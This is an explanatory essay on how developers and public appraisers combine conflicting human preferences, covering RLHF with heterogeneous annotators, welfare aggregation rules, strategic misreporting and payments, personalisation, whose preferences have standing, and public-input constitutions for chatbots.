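Few annotators supply enough labels to train a reward model just for them. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) suggests using everyone's labels to learn which features of a response matter, and each person's labels only to learn how much that person cares about those features. A developer can also sort annotators into groups and fit one model per group. Using fewer groups gives each model more data but forces more people who disagree to share a model.

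### Working back from the consequences

Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer can use separate estimates. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. Suppose a system decides whether a kidney goes to a younger patient or to one who has waited longer. Half of its decisions are large-gain cases, in which the younger patient would gain 10 more years of life than the other patient but has waited 2 fewer years. The rest are small-gain cases, in which the younger patient would gain only 2 more years of life than the other patient and has waited 4 fewer years.

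On a common scale, Ann gets 2 units of utility for each extra year of life and doesn't care about waiting time. Ben gets half a unit for each year the recipient has waited and doesn't care about years of life.

Compared with a coin toss, always picking the younger patient gives the average recipient 3 more years of life, but that recipient has waited 1.5 years less. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this list of average changes the system's impact vector. Because utilities are weighted sums, the vector is enough to calculate each person's gain or loss. Ann gains 2 × 3 = 6, and Ben loses 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. They also prove that each achievable impact, apart from the most extreme ones, corresponds to exactly one setting of the model, so a developer can choose the impact first and then work out which setting produces it.

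With equal weights on Ann and Ben, always picking the younger patient gives the highest total. But the developer might not want to leave Ben worse off than a coin toss would.

| | No limit on harm | Ben no worse off than with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patient chosen, large-gain cases | 100% | 100% |
| Younger patient chosen, small-gain cases | 100% | 25% |
| Change in years of life gained | +3 | +2.25 |
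| Change in years waited | −1.5 | 0 |
| Ann's gain | 6 | 4.5 |
| Ben's gain | −0.75 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5.25** | **4.5** |

A limit on harm works like an extra weight. The developer in effect maximises

(w₁ + m₁)u₁ + (w₂ + m₂)u₂ + … + (w_N + m_N)u_N,

where m is zero for everyone who would be above the limit anyway. In the example, Ben's weight rises from 1 to 2. Picking the younger patient in a small-gain case is worth 4 to Ann and costs Ben 2, so at the new weight these cases are tied and the system can split them.

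The developer can set the limit in other ways, such as capping each person's loss at 5% of the most they could have gained. A limit can also apply to a group's average, although one member's gain could then hide another's loss. To protect whoever is worst off, the developer can set a minimum level of welfare for everyone and raise it as high as possible.

### What happened with real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried the method on four sets of choices, about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The food choices came from 19 people connected with a charity, and the chatbot comparisons from 2,387 annotators. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed over how much each mattered. On trolley problems and chatbot responses, they often wanted opposite things.

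For the chatbot, both ordinary reward training and maximising the sum of annotators' welfare without a limit on harm left some annotators worse off than choosing responses at random. A limit on harm removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and stricter limits lowered it further. A few annotators accounted for nearly all of this drop.

It isn't clear that those annotators had such unusual preferences, because the estimates rest on about 57 comparisons per person. Wojtowicz and colleagues randomly split every annotator's answers in half and used each half to estimate how much each person's inclusion helped or harmed everyone else. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39, compared with 0.90 for the kidney data. A strict limit might therefore leave thousands of people worse off to protect someone whose preferences the developer has misread.

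Assuming that utility is a weighted sum did less damage. Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared terms, so that a tenth extra year of life could matter less than the first. This clearly improved predictions only for kidneys, where ignoring the squared terms would have reduced welfare by 1.1%. The largest such loss in any dataset was 4.0%.

The scale of each person's estimated utilities is a bigger problem because it still depends on how precisely that person chooses. A developer can therefore announce equal weights and still count careful annotators more than hasty ones.

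### The sum, the product and the worst off

A developer who has everyone's utilities on one scale still has to choose how to combine them. Here are three possible policies for Ann and Ben.

| | Policy X | Policy Y | Policy Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Ben's utility | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Sum** | **14** | 12 | 10 |
| **Product** | 24 | **32** | 25 |
| **Utility of the worse off** | 2 | 4 | **5** |

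Each rule picks a different policy. Economists call the product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. It favours even outcomes more than the sum does, but it will accept some inequality if the gain is large enough. Park and colleagues use a formula with an adjustable setting, α, that covers the range from the sum to the worst off:

(1/α) × ln(average of e^(αu)).

As α approaches zero, this becomes the average utility and picks X. It picks Y when α is −0.5 and Z when α is −1.

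The rules also need different information. Ben's utilities could be ten times larger because the developer measured them in a smaller unit, or ten points higher because the developer chose a different zero for Ben's scale.

| Rule | Original numbers | Ben's numbers × 10 | Ben's numbers + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X | Z | X |
| Product | Y | Y | X |
| Worse off | Z | X | X |

To use the sum, the developer must be able to compare the sizes of Ann's and Ben's gains, but it doesn't matter where their scales start. To protect the worse off, the developer must be able to tell which of them is worse off. The product needs neither comparison, because multiplying Ben's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten, so their order stays the same. *FairFRESH* (2026), which is about recommending food to households, proves this and gives small examples in which the choice under the other two rules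 changes. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) draws on the general theory behind such results, in which the comparisons a planner can make determine which rules she can use.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) recommends the product of people's utilities partly for this reason. But the product depends on where each person's scale starts, because a 10% rise in Ann's utility counts the same as a 10% rise in Ben's, and percentages depend on where zero is set. In wage bargaining, zero can be what each side gets if the talks fail. For a chatbot's default answer, it could be a refusal, a random answer or no chatbot.

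A developer could set each person's zero at the utility she gets from her worst available policy. Policy Y then has the highest product, 3 × 2 = 6, and it still wins if the developer measures Ben's utility on a different scale. But if someone proposes a fourth policy that gives Ann 5 and Ben −10, Ben's zero drops to −10 and X wins, even though nobody would choose the new policy.

The main argument for the sum is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Aouad et al. and Wojtowicz et al. both cite. If every person and society as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is, then society must be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Aouad et al. add that society should treat people symmetrically, but that leads to equal weights only once someone has put everyone's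 utilities on a common scale.

Harsanyi's assumption about society is also open to doubt. Suppose a single kidney would give either Ann or Ben a utility of 1 and leave the other with 0. The sum of their expected utilities is 1 whether the developer picks one of them or tosses a coin. The product is 0 if the developer picks, but ¼ with a coin toss, because each then has an expected utility of ½. Someone who thinks the coin toss is fairer has a reason to reject the assumption.

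*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) argues that a planner should add up people's utilities whenever they can be expressed in a common unit. It finds that the best-studied ways of combining people's preferences over lotteries are all sums and differ only in the unit they use. If that is right, much of the disagreement over which rule to use is about the choice of unit, or numéraire.

Some limits on harm do not depend on how each person's utilities are scaled. If Ben is worse off than with a coin toss, he is still worse off when the developer multiplies his utilities by ten. Rescaling also doesn't affect whether he meets a limit set at 5% of the most he could have gained. A developer who is unsure how to compare people could therefore rely more on these limits and less on the total.

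### When exaggerating pays

So far Ann and Ben have told the truth. In the kidney example without a limit, Ben could triple every number he reports. He would then appear to lose 6 in each small-gain case, more than the 4 that Ann gains, so the system would give those kidneys to the patient who has waited longer. Ben's true gain would rise from −0.75 to 0.25. Ann's gain would fall from 6 to 4, and the total would fall from 5.25 to 4.25.

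Annotators who only compare responses can exaggerate too. Someone who would honestly pick the gentle answer 60% of the time can pick it every time, which makes a mild preference look strong. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their version of ordinary reward training, exaggerating more always helps the annotator more.

Protecting the worst off doesn't stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Park and colleagues imagine annotators who state how probable each of two answers should be. One wants the first answer 60% of the time, and all the others want it 20% of the time. A cautious rule takes the lowest figure anyone gives for each answer, 20% and 40%, and scales them up to total 100%, giving 33% and 67%. If the lone annotator claims to want the first answer 87% of the time, the lowest figures become 20% and 13%, and the result is the 60% and 40% he wanted, however many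 people disagree with him.

People can also exploit limits on harm by misreporting their preferences. If the system may not leave Ben worse off than a coin toss would, tripling his numbers has no effect. But if he pretends to mind losing the large-gain cases as much as the small-gain ones, the system has to compensate him by giving him all of the small-gain cases instead of three-quarters of them.

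One person who misreports her preferences can greatly reduce the welfare an AI system achieves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which one annotator overstates her interest in a feature that nobody cares about. The method the paper examines then produces a system that achieves almost none of the welfare it could have.

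### Charging people for their influence

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment is a standard way in economics to give people a reason to report their preferences honestly. Each person pays the amount that everyone else loses because she takes part. Suppose Ann would pay £10 for a chatbot to be blunt by default, while Ben would pay £4 and Cara £3 for it to be gentle. Blunt wins by £10 to £7. Without Ann, the chatbot would have been gentle by default, so she pays the £7 that Ben and Cara lose and is still £3 better off.

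Ben could claim that the gentle default is worth £8 to him. Gentle would then win by £11 to £10. But without Ben, Ann's £10 would have beaten Cara's £3, so he would have to pay the £7 difference. The gentle default is worth only £4 to him, so he does better by telling the truth.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt these payments to language models. They consider groups, such as hospitals, that share the cost of training one model but want slightly different things from it. Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by reporting more extreme preferences than it has. The payments make it best for each group to report its true preferences, whatever the other groups report.

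The payments can't also be used to compensate the losers. If the developer passed Ann's £7 on to Ben and Cara, they would have a reason to overstate their losses.

Payments also give more influence to people with more money. Sun and colleagues assume that each group's utility is the value it gets from the model minus what it pays, which treats a pound as worth the same to everyone. Suppose Ann earns £60,000, Ben and Cara earn £20,000 each, and λ, the utility of an extra pound, is 1/income. A pound then matters three times as much to Ben and Cara as to Ann. For every 10 units of utility that Ann gains from the blunt default, Ben and Cara together lose 21, but Ann still wins because her gain is larger in pounds. A developer could triple Ben's and Cara's amounts, much as governments apply income weights, but people would then have a reason to understate their incomes.

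In advertising, money already decides who gets the space. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, propose an auction for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. Every advertiser supplies its own language model and a bid. With two advertisers, the first one's share of influence is

b₁ / (b₁ + b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the bids. Suppose a resort bids £3 and an airline bids £1. If the resort's model gives the next word a 60% chance of being "beach" and the airline's gives it 20%, the combined chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. When Dütting and colleagues tried this with an invented resort and airline, middling shares produced a joint advertisement for both. What an advertiser pays depends on the lowest bids that would have changed the words in its favour, as in an auction where the winner pays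 the second-highest bid.

This kind of auction suits a resort and an airline better than it suits patients who disagree about how a chatbot should discuss a diagnosis. Charging annotators may also be hard, because they normally expect to be paid. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Park and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that a government could impose the charges through taxes.

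### Voting and random choice

Without payments, a developer can remove the reward for exaggerating by ignoring how strongly people feel. If the system settles each kind of decision by a vote, tripling Ben's numbers has no effect, because only the direction of his preference counts. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a rule is strategy-proof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting. The drawback, as in the diagnosis example, is that 70 people who slightly preferred the blunt answer would outvote 30 who found it very distressing.

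Another strategy-proof rule is to draw a person at random for each decision and do what she would do. A minority of 30% then gets its way 30% of the time instead of never. The developer doesn't have to run the lottery, because a single model can give answers in the same proportions as the lottery would. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the share of the best achievable gain over a coin toss that this rule would lose.

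| Decision | Average lead of the majority over the minority | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

Random choice loses less value when more people agree. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the losses as limited, which seems fair for kidneys but too optimistic for trolley problems. In the worst case, where a small group feels strongly and a large majority mildly disagrees, the rule can lose almost all of the possible value.

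Ordinary reward training is more like this lottery than it appears. Suppose the training questions resemble the ones the system will face, and the system picks each answer as often as the reward model predicts annotators would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that everyone then fares as well, on average, as if a randomly drawn annotator had answered each question. The training would also be strategy-proof if annotators never wavered. Real annotators can gain by exaggerating because they sometimes waver, and how often they do affects the result.

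Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof training method with k annotators can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem that rules out nearly all strategy-proof methods except those that always obey one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

They avoid this problem by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the system's behaviour independently. Their method estimates how much each annotator cares about a feature and uses a cautious version of the median. If three annotators put weights of −1, 1 and 10 on brevity, the median is 1, and it stays at 1 if the third claims 100, while the average jumps from 3.3 to 33.3. Annotators therefore have little to gain by lying under this method, and under further assumptions the loss of welfare shrinks as the numbers of annotators and labels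 grow. But the median would also stay at 1 if the third annotator really did care that much about brevity.

### Letting everyone have their own version

Many conflicts disappear if a chatbot can behave differently for each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes training on pooled preferences as a temporary solution and proposes that models adapt to each user within universal limits. This doesn't require a separate model for each user. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a system that has learned how preferences usually vary can estimate a new user's preferences from a handful of choices.

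Personalisation has risks even for the user. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds that criminals could use a stolen profile to write a more convincing phishing message.

A less intrusive option is to offer everyone the same short list and let each person choose from it. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can help people whose tastes differ from the designer's. In the paper's example, a driver choosing among three routes picks her favourite 90% of the time and otherwise picks the second best by mistake. If a navigation app leaves out the second-best route, she always picks her favourite, even if the app left it out for reasons she doesn't share.

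Someone still has to decide what goes on the list. Suppose there are ten routes and three equally large groups of drivers, each with a different favourite. A driver finds her favourite 30% of the time when choosing among all ten routes, and 80% of the time when choosing between two that include it. A fixed list of two favourites helps two groups but leaves out the third group's favourite. If the app picks two of the three favourites at random each time, every driver finds hers about 53% of the time. The average success rate is the same for both lists, but only the random one makes every group better off than choosing among all ten. Song and colleagues call this uplift, and they prove that in some cases only a randomised algorithm can achieve it.

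Uplift counts only the people who use the app. Suppose 500 drivers a day each save two minutes by taking a residential street. At £10 an hour, the time saved is worth about £167. If the 40 households on the street would each pay £6 a day to remove the traffic, they lose £240, so the net effect is a loss of about £73 a day even though every driver has the route she wants. Better personalisation would send more drivers down the street, because the residents' preferences aren't part of any driver's profile. The developer could cap traffic on that street and still let drivers choose freely among routes, but to set the cap it would have to weigh the residents' sleep against the drivers' two minutes.

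## Whose preferences count, and in what role

If the app's developer counts the sleep lost by households on the residential street, a daily gain becomes a loss. Economists call the question of whose gains and losses to count "standing". Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae brought the term into cost-benefit analysis in 1986 from the courts, where it refers to who may bring a particular case. The analyst must also decide what to ask people who have standing, because the route someone would pay to use may not be the road she thinks the government should build.

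### Foreigners, future people and thieves

Carbon dioxide from an American power station does harm all over the world. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office compared two official estimates of that harm. The estimate that counted damage to everyone was about $50 a tonne. The first Trump administration's estimate, which counted only damage within the United States, was about $7. If a power company could avoid emitting a tonne for $20, a regulator using the first estimate would require it to, but a regulator using the second would not. The argument for counting only domestic damage is that a government acts for the people who elect and fund it. But if every government reasons this way, none will spend $20 to prevent $50 of damage, and people in every country may end up worse off.

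The A428 appraisal includes travellers who have not been born yet. Because they can't answer surveys, it values their time using earlier travellers' answers, adjusted for income growth. An analyst could instead count only what people alive today would pay on their descendants' behalf, but that would give no weight to a generation that nobody alive today cared about.

Thieves are the standard hard case. Suppose better street lighting prevents the theft of a bicycle that is worth £1,000 to its owner and £300 to the thief. If the thief has standing, the lighting is worth only £700, because his £300 loss offsets part of the owner's gain. Hardly anyone would calculate it that way, but the rule "count everyone's willingness to pay" allows it. William Trumbull replied to Whittington and MacRae in 1990 that the principles behind appraisal already settle most such cases. An analyst has to respect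 social constraints, such as property law, as well as physical ones, and the thief never had a right to the bicycle. The thief still has standing in other respects, so if the lighting stops him from tripping on a kerb, that benefit counts as it would for anyone else.

Trumbull's answer works for bicycles but is much weaker when the law itself is unjust. An analyst who followed the property law of a slave state would have recorded abolition as a loss to the owners and might have recorded nothing for the people they enslaved.

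### Preferences for other people's harm

Some people would pay to make others worse off, without breaking any law. Suppose a hostel for refugees would be worth £1,500 to its residents, and each of 400 neighbours would pay £5 to keep it out. The neighbours' total of £2,000 exceeds the residents' £1,500, so the hostel would be rejected. But if £3 of each £5 reflects the noise they expect and £2 reflects dislike of foreigners, counting only the noise reduces their total to £1,200, and the hostel should open. Analysts can't separate the two motives if a survey records only the amount each person would pay.

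John Harsanyi, whose theorem is the main argument for adding up utilities, would have left out the £2. He argued in 1977 that sadism, envy, resentment and malice should be excluded from the sum, because goodwill towards someone can't oblige us to help him hurt others. This seems right for the hostel, but it requires the analyst to judge motives, and neighbours who know the rule will say they are objecting to noise. The line is also hard to draw, because the same preference can be seen as envy or as a complaint about unfairness. An analyst could avoid judging motives by ignoring all preferences about other people's lives, but that would exclude kindness too.

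Reward training also does not account for why an annotator prefers a response. Picking a response because it mocks immigrants raises its score as much as picking it because it is clear.

### What people buy and what they vote for

The philosopher Mark Sagoff asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild, and many more said they would go if Disney built the resort. But when he asked whether the government should allow it, nearly all said no. Sagoff concluded that people have preferences as consumers, about what they want for themselves, and judgements as citizens, about what their society should do. In his view, adding up consumer preferences can't answer a question about what society should do.

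Whether the two roles lead to different numbers is something researchers can test. Mouter and Chorus (2016), in *Value of Time*, recruited 719 Dutch people who drove to work at least three days a week. Each made 16 choices about saving between 2 and 11 minutes a trip, under one of eight descriptions of the situation. Four of the descriptions used a cost per trip:

| What the commuter chooses | Where the money comes from | Value of an hour |
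|---|---|---|
| A faster route | Her own pocket | €3.00 |
| A wider road | Her own pocket | €1.92 |
| A wider road | Taxes already collected | €6.18 |
| A wider road that 100,000 people use | Taxes already collected | €6.48 |

People valued an hour about twice as highly when the government would provide it from existing taxes as when they would buy it themselves. The cost coefficients were almost the same in the two cases, but the time coefficient was nearly twice as large when the government would provide the hour. Mouter and Chorus infer that people are as careful with tax money as with their own but value time more when the government saves it for them. This inference is less certain than the doubling. Each coefficient includes choice precision, β, so comparing a coefficient between the two groups requires both groups to have chosen equally consistently. The doubling doesn't require this,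 because the value of an hour is the ratio of the time coefficient to the cost coefficient, and β cancels in that ratio.

The model also has no term for liking or disliking road building in general, so a commuter who simply thinks governments should build roads looks like someone who values her time highly. Mouter and Chorus left the term out because they wanted to know how much tax money a person would let the government spend on a road before opposing it.

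The gap was wider for a road the respondent would never use. People accepted €7.51 per taxpayer from existing taxes for each minute saved per trip, but only €1.12 as their own contribution. The second group read nothing about anyone else contributing, which could explain part of the gap, because someone can want a road and still refuse to pay for it alone.

### Speed and safety

Drivers choosing a route and governments designing one can both trade travel time against safety. *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?* (Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee, 2017) reports five stated-choice experiments on this trade-off, in which respondents chose between routes as drivers, or between routes or policies as citizens. They put substantially more weight on safety relative to time as citizens than as drivers. *Terechte kritiek op MKBA-methodiek* (2017), a Dutch summary of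 the work, notes that using the citizens' values would make schemes that prevent accidents score better in appraisals and schemes that cause them score worse.

To find out why people choose differently as drivers and as citizens, Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee ran four more experiments in which people chose in both roles and then gave their reasons. *The consumer-citizen duality* sorts the reasons into five about how people perceive risk and five about what governments ought to do. Drivers thought that the risk on any one trip was trivial, that they could control it, or that their own risk was below average. As citizens, some said that the government has a duty of care, or that it should make roads safe so that drivers can take the fastest one without worrying.

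Most drivers can't have a risk well below that of the typical driver, so a value of safety based on drivers' belief that their own risk is that low is too low, even as a measure of what they want for themselves. An appraiser who defers to people's preferences as consumers should therefore correct it. A belief about the duty of care isn't a mistake about risk, so it gives the appraiser a reason to change the figure only if she thinks people's preferences as citizens are the ones that should count.

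The economist Nick Hanley objects that critics of consumer values have good anecdotes but no convincing alternative grounded in economic theory. One difficulty with including people's concern for others is double counting. Suppose a road saves Ann time worth £10 to her and costs her £12 in tax. Ben will never use the road, but he values each pound Ann gains at 50p. If a survey asks him only about her time, he would pay £5, so the benefits total £15 against a cost of £12 and the road passes. But Ann is £2 worse off, and Ben is therefore £1 worse off. An analyst who includes people's concern for others' gains has to include their concern for others' costs.

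### Giving citizens the budget

Participatory value evaluation avoids some of this by showing people the effects and the cost. Participants see a list of public projects and choose which to fund from a fixed budget. Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2021), in *Contrasting the recommendations of participatory value evaluation and cost-benefit analysis*, compared the method with a standard appraisal of the same 16 transport projects around Amsterdam. The projects would cost €386.5 million in total, and participants had €100 million to spend. They could leave money for the following year or delegate the choice to an expert, which about 15% did. In two of the four rounds they could also raise or lower taxes. The survey company recruited 9,607 people, and 2,498 finished.

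The researchers used the choices to estimate the probability that each project would improve welfare compared with keeping the money, counting every citizen equally. Here are six of the projects.

| Project | Cost (€m) | Net benefit in appraisal (€m) | Rank in appraisal | Probability from citizens' choices | Rank from citizens' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway fly-over | 40 | 106.9 | 1 | 41% | 13 |
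| Faster road link in Zaandam | 50 | 77.7 | 3 | 35% | 15 |
| City-centre car tunnel, separating cars from cyclists | 40 | 46.9 | 6 | 56% | 1 |
| Pedestrian tunnel in Ilpendam | 3 | 26.8 | 7 | 55% | 2 |
| Traffic safety lessons for children | 50 | 26.1 | 8 | 54% | 3 |
| New bus link | 50 | −26.0 | 16 | 31% | 16 |

The four car projects ranked highest in the appraisal, while citizens ranked the four safety projects highest. By the appraisal's figures, the best package for €100 million had a net benefit of €419.3 million, compared with only €120.9 million for the citizens' best package, which consisted of the three safety projects in the table and a bridge for cyclists and pedestrians.

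Most of the difference comes from the value of time. Participants treated one death as equivalent to 8.3 serious injuries, close to the 8.7 in the Dutch guidelines. But in the appraisal, saving travellers a million minutes every working day is worth as much as preventing about 14 deaths a year, while in the participants' choices it was worth as much as preventing about 0.3 deaths a year. The 0.3 estimate is imprecise and doesn't differ significantly from zero.

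It may also understate how much participants cared about time. In the fitted model, much of a project's appeal comes from a constant that doesn't depend on how many minutes it saves or deaths it prevents. Someone who funds traffic lessons because road deaths matter might do so whether the lessons prevent one death a year or one in ten years. An appraiser would say this person ignored the numbers. Participants might answer that they had other reasons, and some did. One Amsterdam resident used leftover money to help places outside the city, a concern that people can't express when choosing between two routes.

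The ranking is also less certain than it looks. Most of the probabilities are close to 50%, partly because anyone who picked both the city-centre tunnel and the traffic lessons had spent 90% of the budget, which left little information about the other 14 projects. Older people, men and people with high incomes were overrepresented. Participants also favoured projects near their homes, and in Purmerend, a town north of Amsterdam, 28% chose only local ones, so giving people a public budget does not by itself make them think like citizens. When the researchers reweighted the sample by area, the two best packages swapped places, but all of the top ten still included the tunnel and the lessons.

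### One total for people who disagree about fairness

Even if everyone agreed on whom to count and what to ask, readers of an appraisal would still disagree about how to weigh the answers. Suppose a council is considering two bypasses. Drivers who earn £60,000 would gain, and residents who earn £20,000 would lose.

| | First bypass | Second bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' gain | £300,000 | £120,000 |
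| Residents' loss | £200,000 | £20,000 |
| **Total in pounds** | **£100,000** | **£100,000** |
| **Total with income weights (η = 1)** | **−£200,000** | **£40,000** |

A councillor who counts every pound equally is indifferent between the two. One who uses income weights wants the second and would vote against the first, but she can't tell them apart if she sees only the total in pounds.

Nyborg (2014), in *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-making*, makes this point in general terms. The change in welfare from a project is

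s₁λ₁(W₁ − C₁) + s₂λ₂(W₂ − C₂) + …,

where W is what a person would pay for the project, C is what she actually has to pay, and s is the social weight on her wellbeing. The s's are moral judgements, and estimating the λ's takes some judgement too, so each member of a council or parliament may have a different set. A single total is the output of one social welfare function. What the members need is information that each can put into her own. Publishing a weighted total doesn't solve the problem, since in principle every member would need a separate one.

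Nyborg argues that advising the councillor to vote for the bypass with the larger total, and to leave the residents' losses to the tax system, is advice for a dictator. The councillor doesn't set income tax, and she may be out of office when parliament next debates it.

Nyborg's alternative is cost-impact analysis, proposed in 1998 by a Norwegian expert group she belonged to. The analyst reports costs in money and lists the other effects in whatever units are easiest to understand, such as birds saved or the share of residents protected from noise. The analyst can still report total willingness to pay, provided she calls it that and not "net benefit".

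The main objection is that people handle long lists badly. Cass Sunstein argues that systematically adding up effects keeps officials from overlooking important ones, and Nyborg accepts that he has a point. A councillor with forty rows to read in an evening may base her decision on the three she remembers. A short table of gains and losses by group, like the one for the bypasses, would probably help her more than the total alone or the full list.

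A developer can use such a table when choosing rules for a chatbot. But reward training needs a single score for each response, so somebody has to choose the social welfare function before training starts.

### Annotators as users, citizens and employees

In 2020 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, examined proposals for AI systems that act on the combined ethical views of society. He argued that society has no single combined view to find. Designers have to decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). They can't leave these decisions to the AI system, because it needs the answers before it can work out what society wants. He added that designers who reject basing an AI system on society's views still have to decide whether to count future generations or the system itself.

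AI researchers say little about standing. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow, and only 29 papers gave the number of people who rated responses, which was usually below 100. The sample ends in 2024, and the percentages are approximate because two readers given the same paper agreed about 80% of the time on whether it specified whose values it used.

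OpenAI disclosed more than most developers about whose preferences shaped InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made this kind of training standard. About 40 contractors supplied the labels, and the company wrote that the model followed the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than human values in general. A larger pool of labelers would not necessarily be better, because annotation, like travel surveys, can miss people who are too busy to take part.

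The role that annotators play matters as much as who they are. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving. An annotator who imagines being the landlord may prefer the fiercest letter, while one who judges on society's behalf may prefer a response that explains the lawful procedure. The tenant isn't part of the conversation, so he has standing only if the annotator gives it to him.

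OpenAI's contractors worked under both standards. Their instructions put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and avoiding harm first when they evaluated the finished model. They were also employees following a rulebook, a role that participants in the Dutch experiments did not have. If an annotator picks the lawful letter because the guidelines require it, her choice is evidence about the company's preferences and perhaps not about her own. Smart and colleagues also describe a growing use of language models in place of human annotators, which moves the process further from anyone who might be affected.

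### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public about the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a written list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training. It then trained a small model on this constitution.

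The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. It put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it did about as well on language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's version and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

All three of Baum's decisions shaped this result. Only American adults had standing, although people elsewhere use chatbots too, and the organisers also screened out people unfamiliar with AI. Participants judged general principles rather than particular answers, so they voted more as citizens than as users. Moderators removed hateful statements before votes for them were counted, much as Harsanyi would have wished. Because the method selected for agreement, it left out the statements that divided people most, such as those about whether an AI should put the common good ahead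 of individual liberty. A developer still has to settle those disputes some other way.

In 2025, OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked four possible responses to each of a set of contentious prompts, both by personal preference and by what they thought best for the world, so the data cover both roles. OpenAI compared these rankings with what the Model Spec implied and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, the company decided what to change. It revised some passages but rejected other changes. Participants were more willing than OpenAI to allow political messages tailored to particular groups, for example, but the company kept its restriction because of the risk of mass persuasion.

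### Are preferences the right raw material?

Some critics think the main mistake is treating preferences as a stand-in for values, which better sampling and clearer roles would not fix. Smart and colleagues found this substitution in 82% of the papers they read. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference is only the end product of someone's values and reasons, and that developers who record the ranking lose the reasons. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards.

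Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop the criticism in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A record of someone scrolling through a feed for three hours looks the same whether she is enjoying her friends' company or can't stop. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings make a dispute with arguments on both sides look like a difference in taste. Economists often reply that an analyst can correct preferences for mistakes, addiction or missing information. Edelman and colleagues answer that someone first has to decide what counts as an addiction or as enough information, and that no set of preferences can settle this. They also think written principles are not enough, and cite the statement "The AI should be fun" from a public-input exercise as one that nobody could apply consistently.

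The proposed "thick models of value" record what a value is for and how it relates to others. One example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tested with 500 Americans in 2024. Participants discussed hard cases with a chatbot, including how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what they would pay attention to when making such a choice, which helped them get past slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one of the resulting values to another would have become wiser. About 89% said the process represented them well.

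That result is encouraging, and the method probably gives a developer better material than a quick choice between two responses. But a defender of preferences can point out that judging one value wiser than another is itself a comparison between two options. People will sometimes disagree about it, and then the developer has to decide whose comparisons to include and how to combine them. Two people who explain their values carefully may find that they both want the girl to have time to talk to someone she trusts. They may also understand each other perfectly and still disagree about what the chatbot should tell her.

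Richer ("thick") models also give designers more power to decide whose preferences count. Edelman and colleagues describe an approach that leaves out aims that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. That filter would remove some shallow answers, but it could also remove the answer of a tenant facing eviction, who has good reason to put money first. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, so there is little evidence yet about how often such filters would exclude people whom a simple preference survey would count.

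## How the total is used in the decision

In Britain, analysts' total of people's preferences is only advice to the ministers who decide whether to build a road. They can reject a scheme with a high total or approve one with a low total. When a developer trains a language model on a reward score, nobody decides case by case whether to follow the score, so an error in it directly affects the model's behaviour.

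### What a British minister sees

The Department for Transport's *Value for Money Framework* (2024) asks officials to assign each scheme a category, such as the "medium" that the A428 received. They base the category on the ratio of benefits to cost, the risks, and the effects that have no price, which they rate on a seven-point scale from "large adverse" to "large beneficial". They must also report how the effects vary between social groups.

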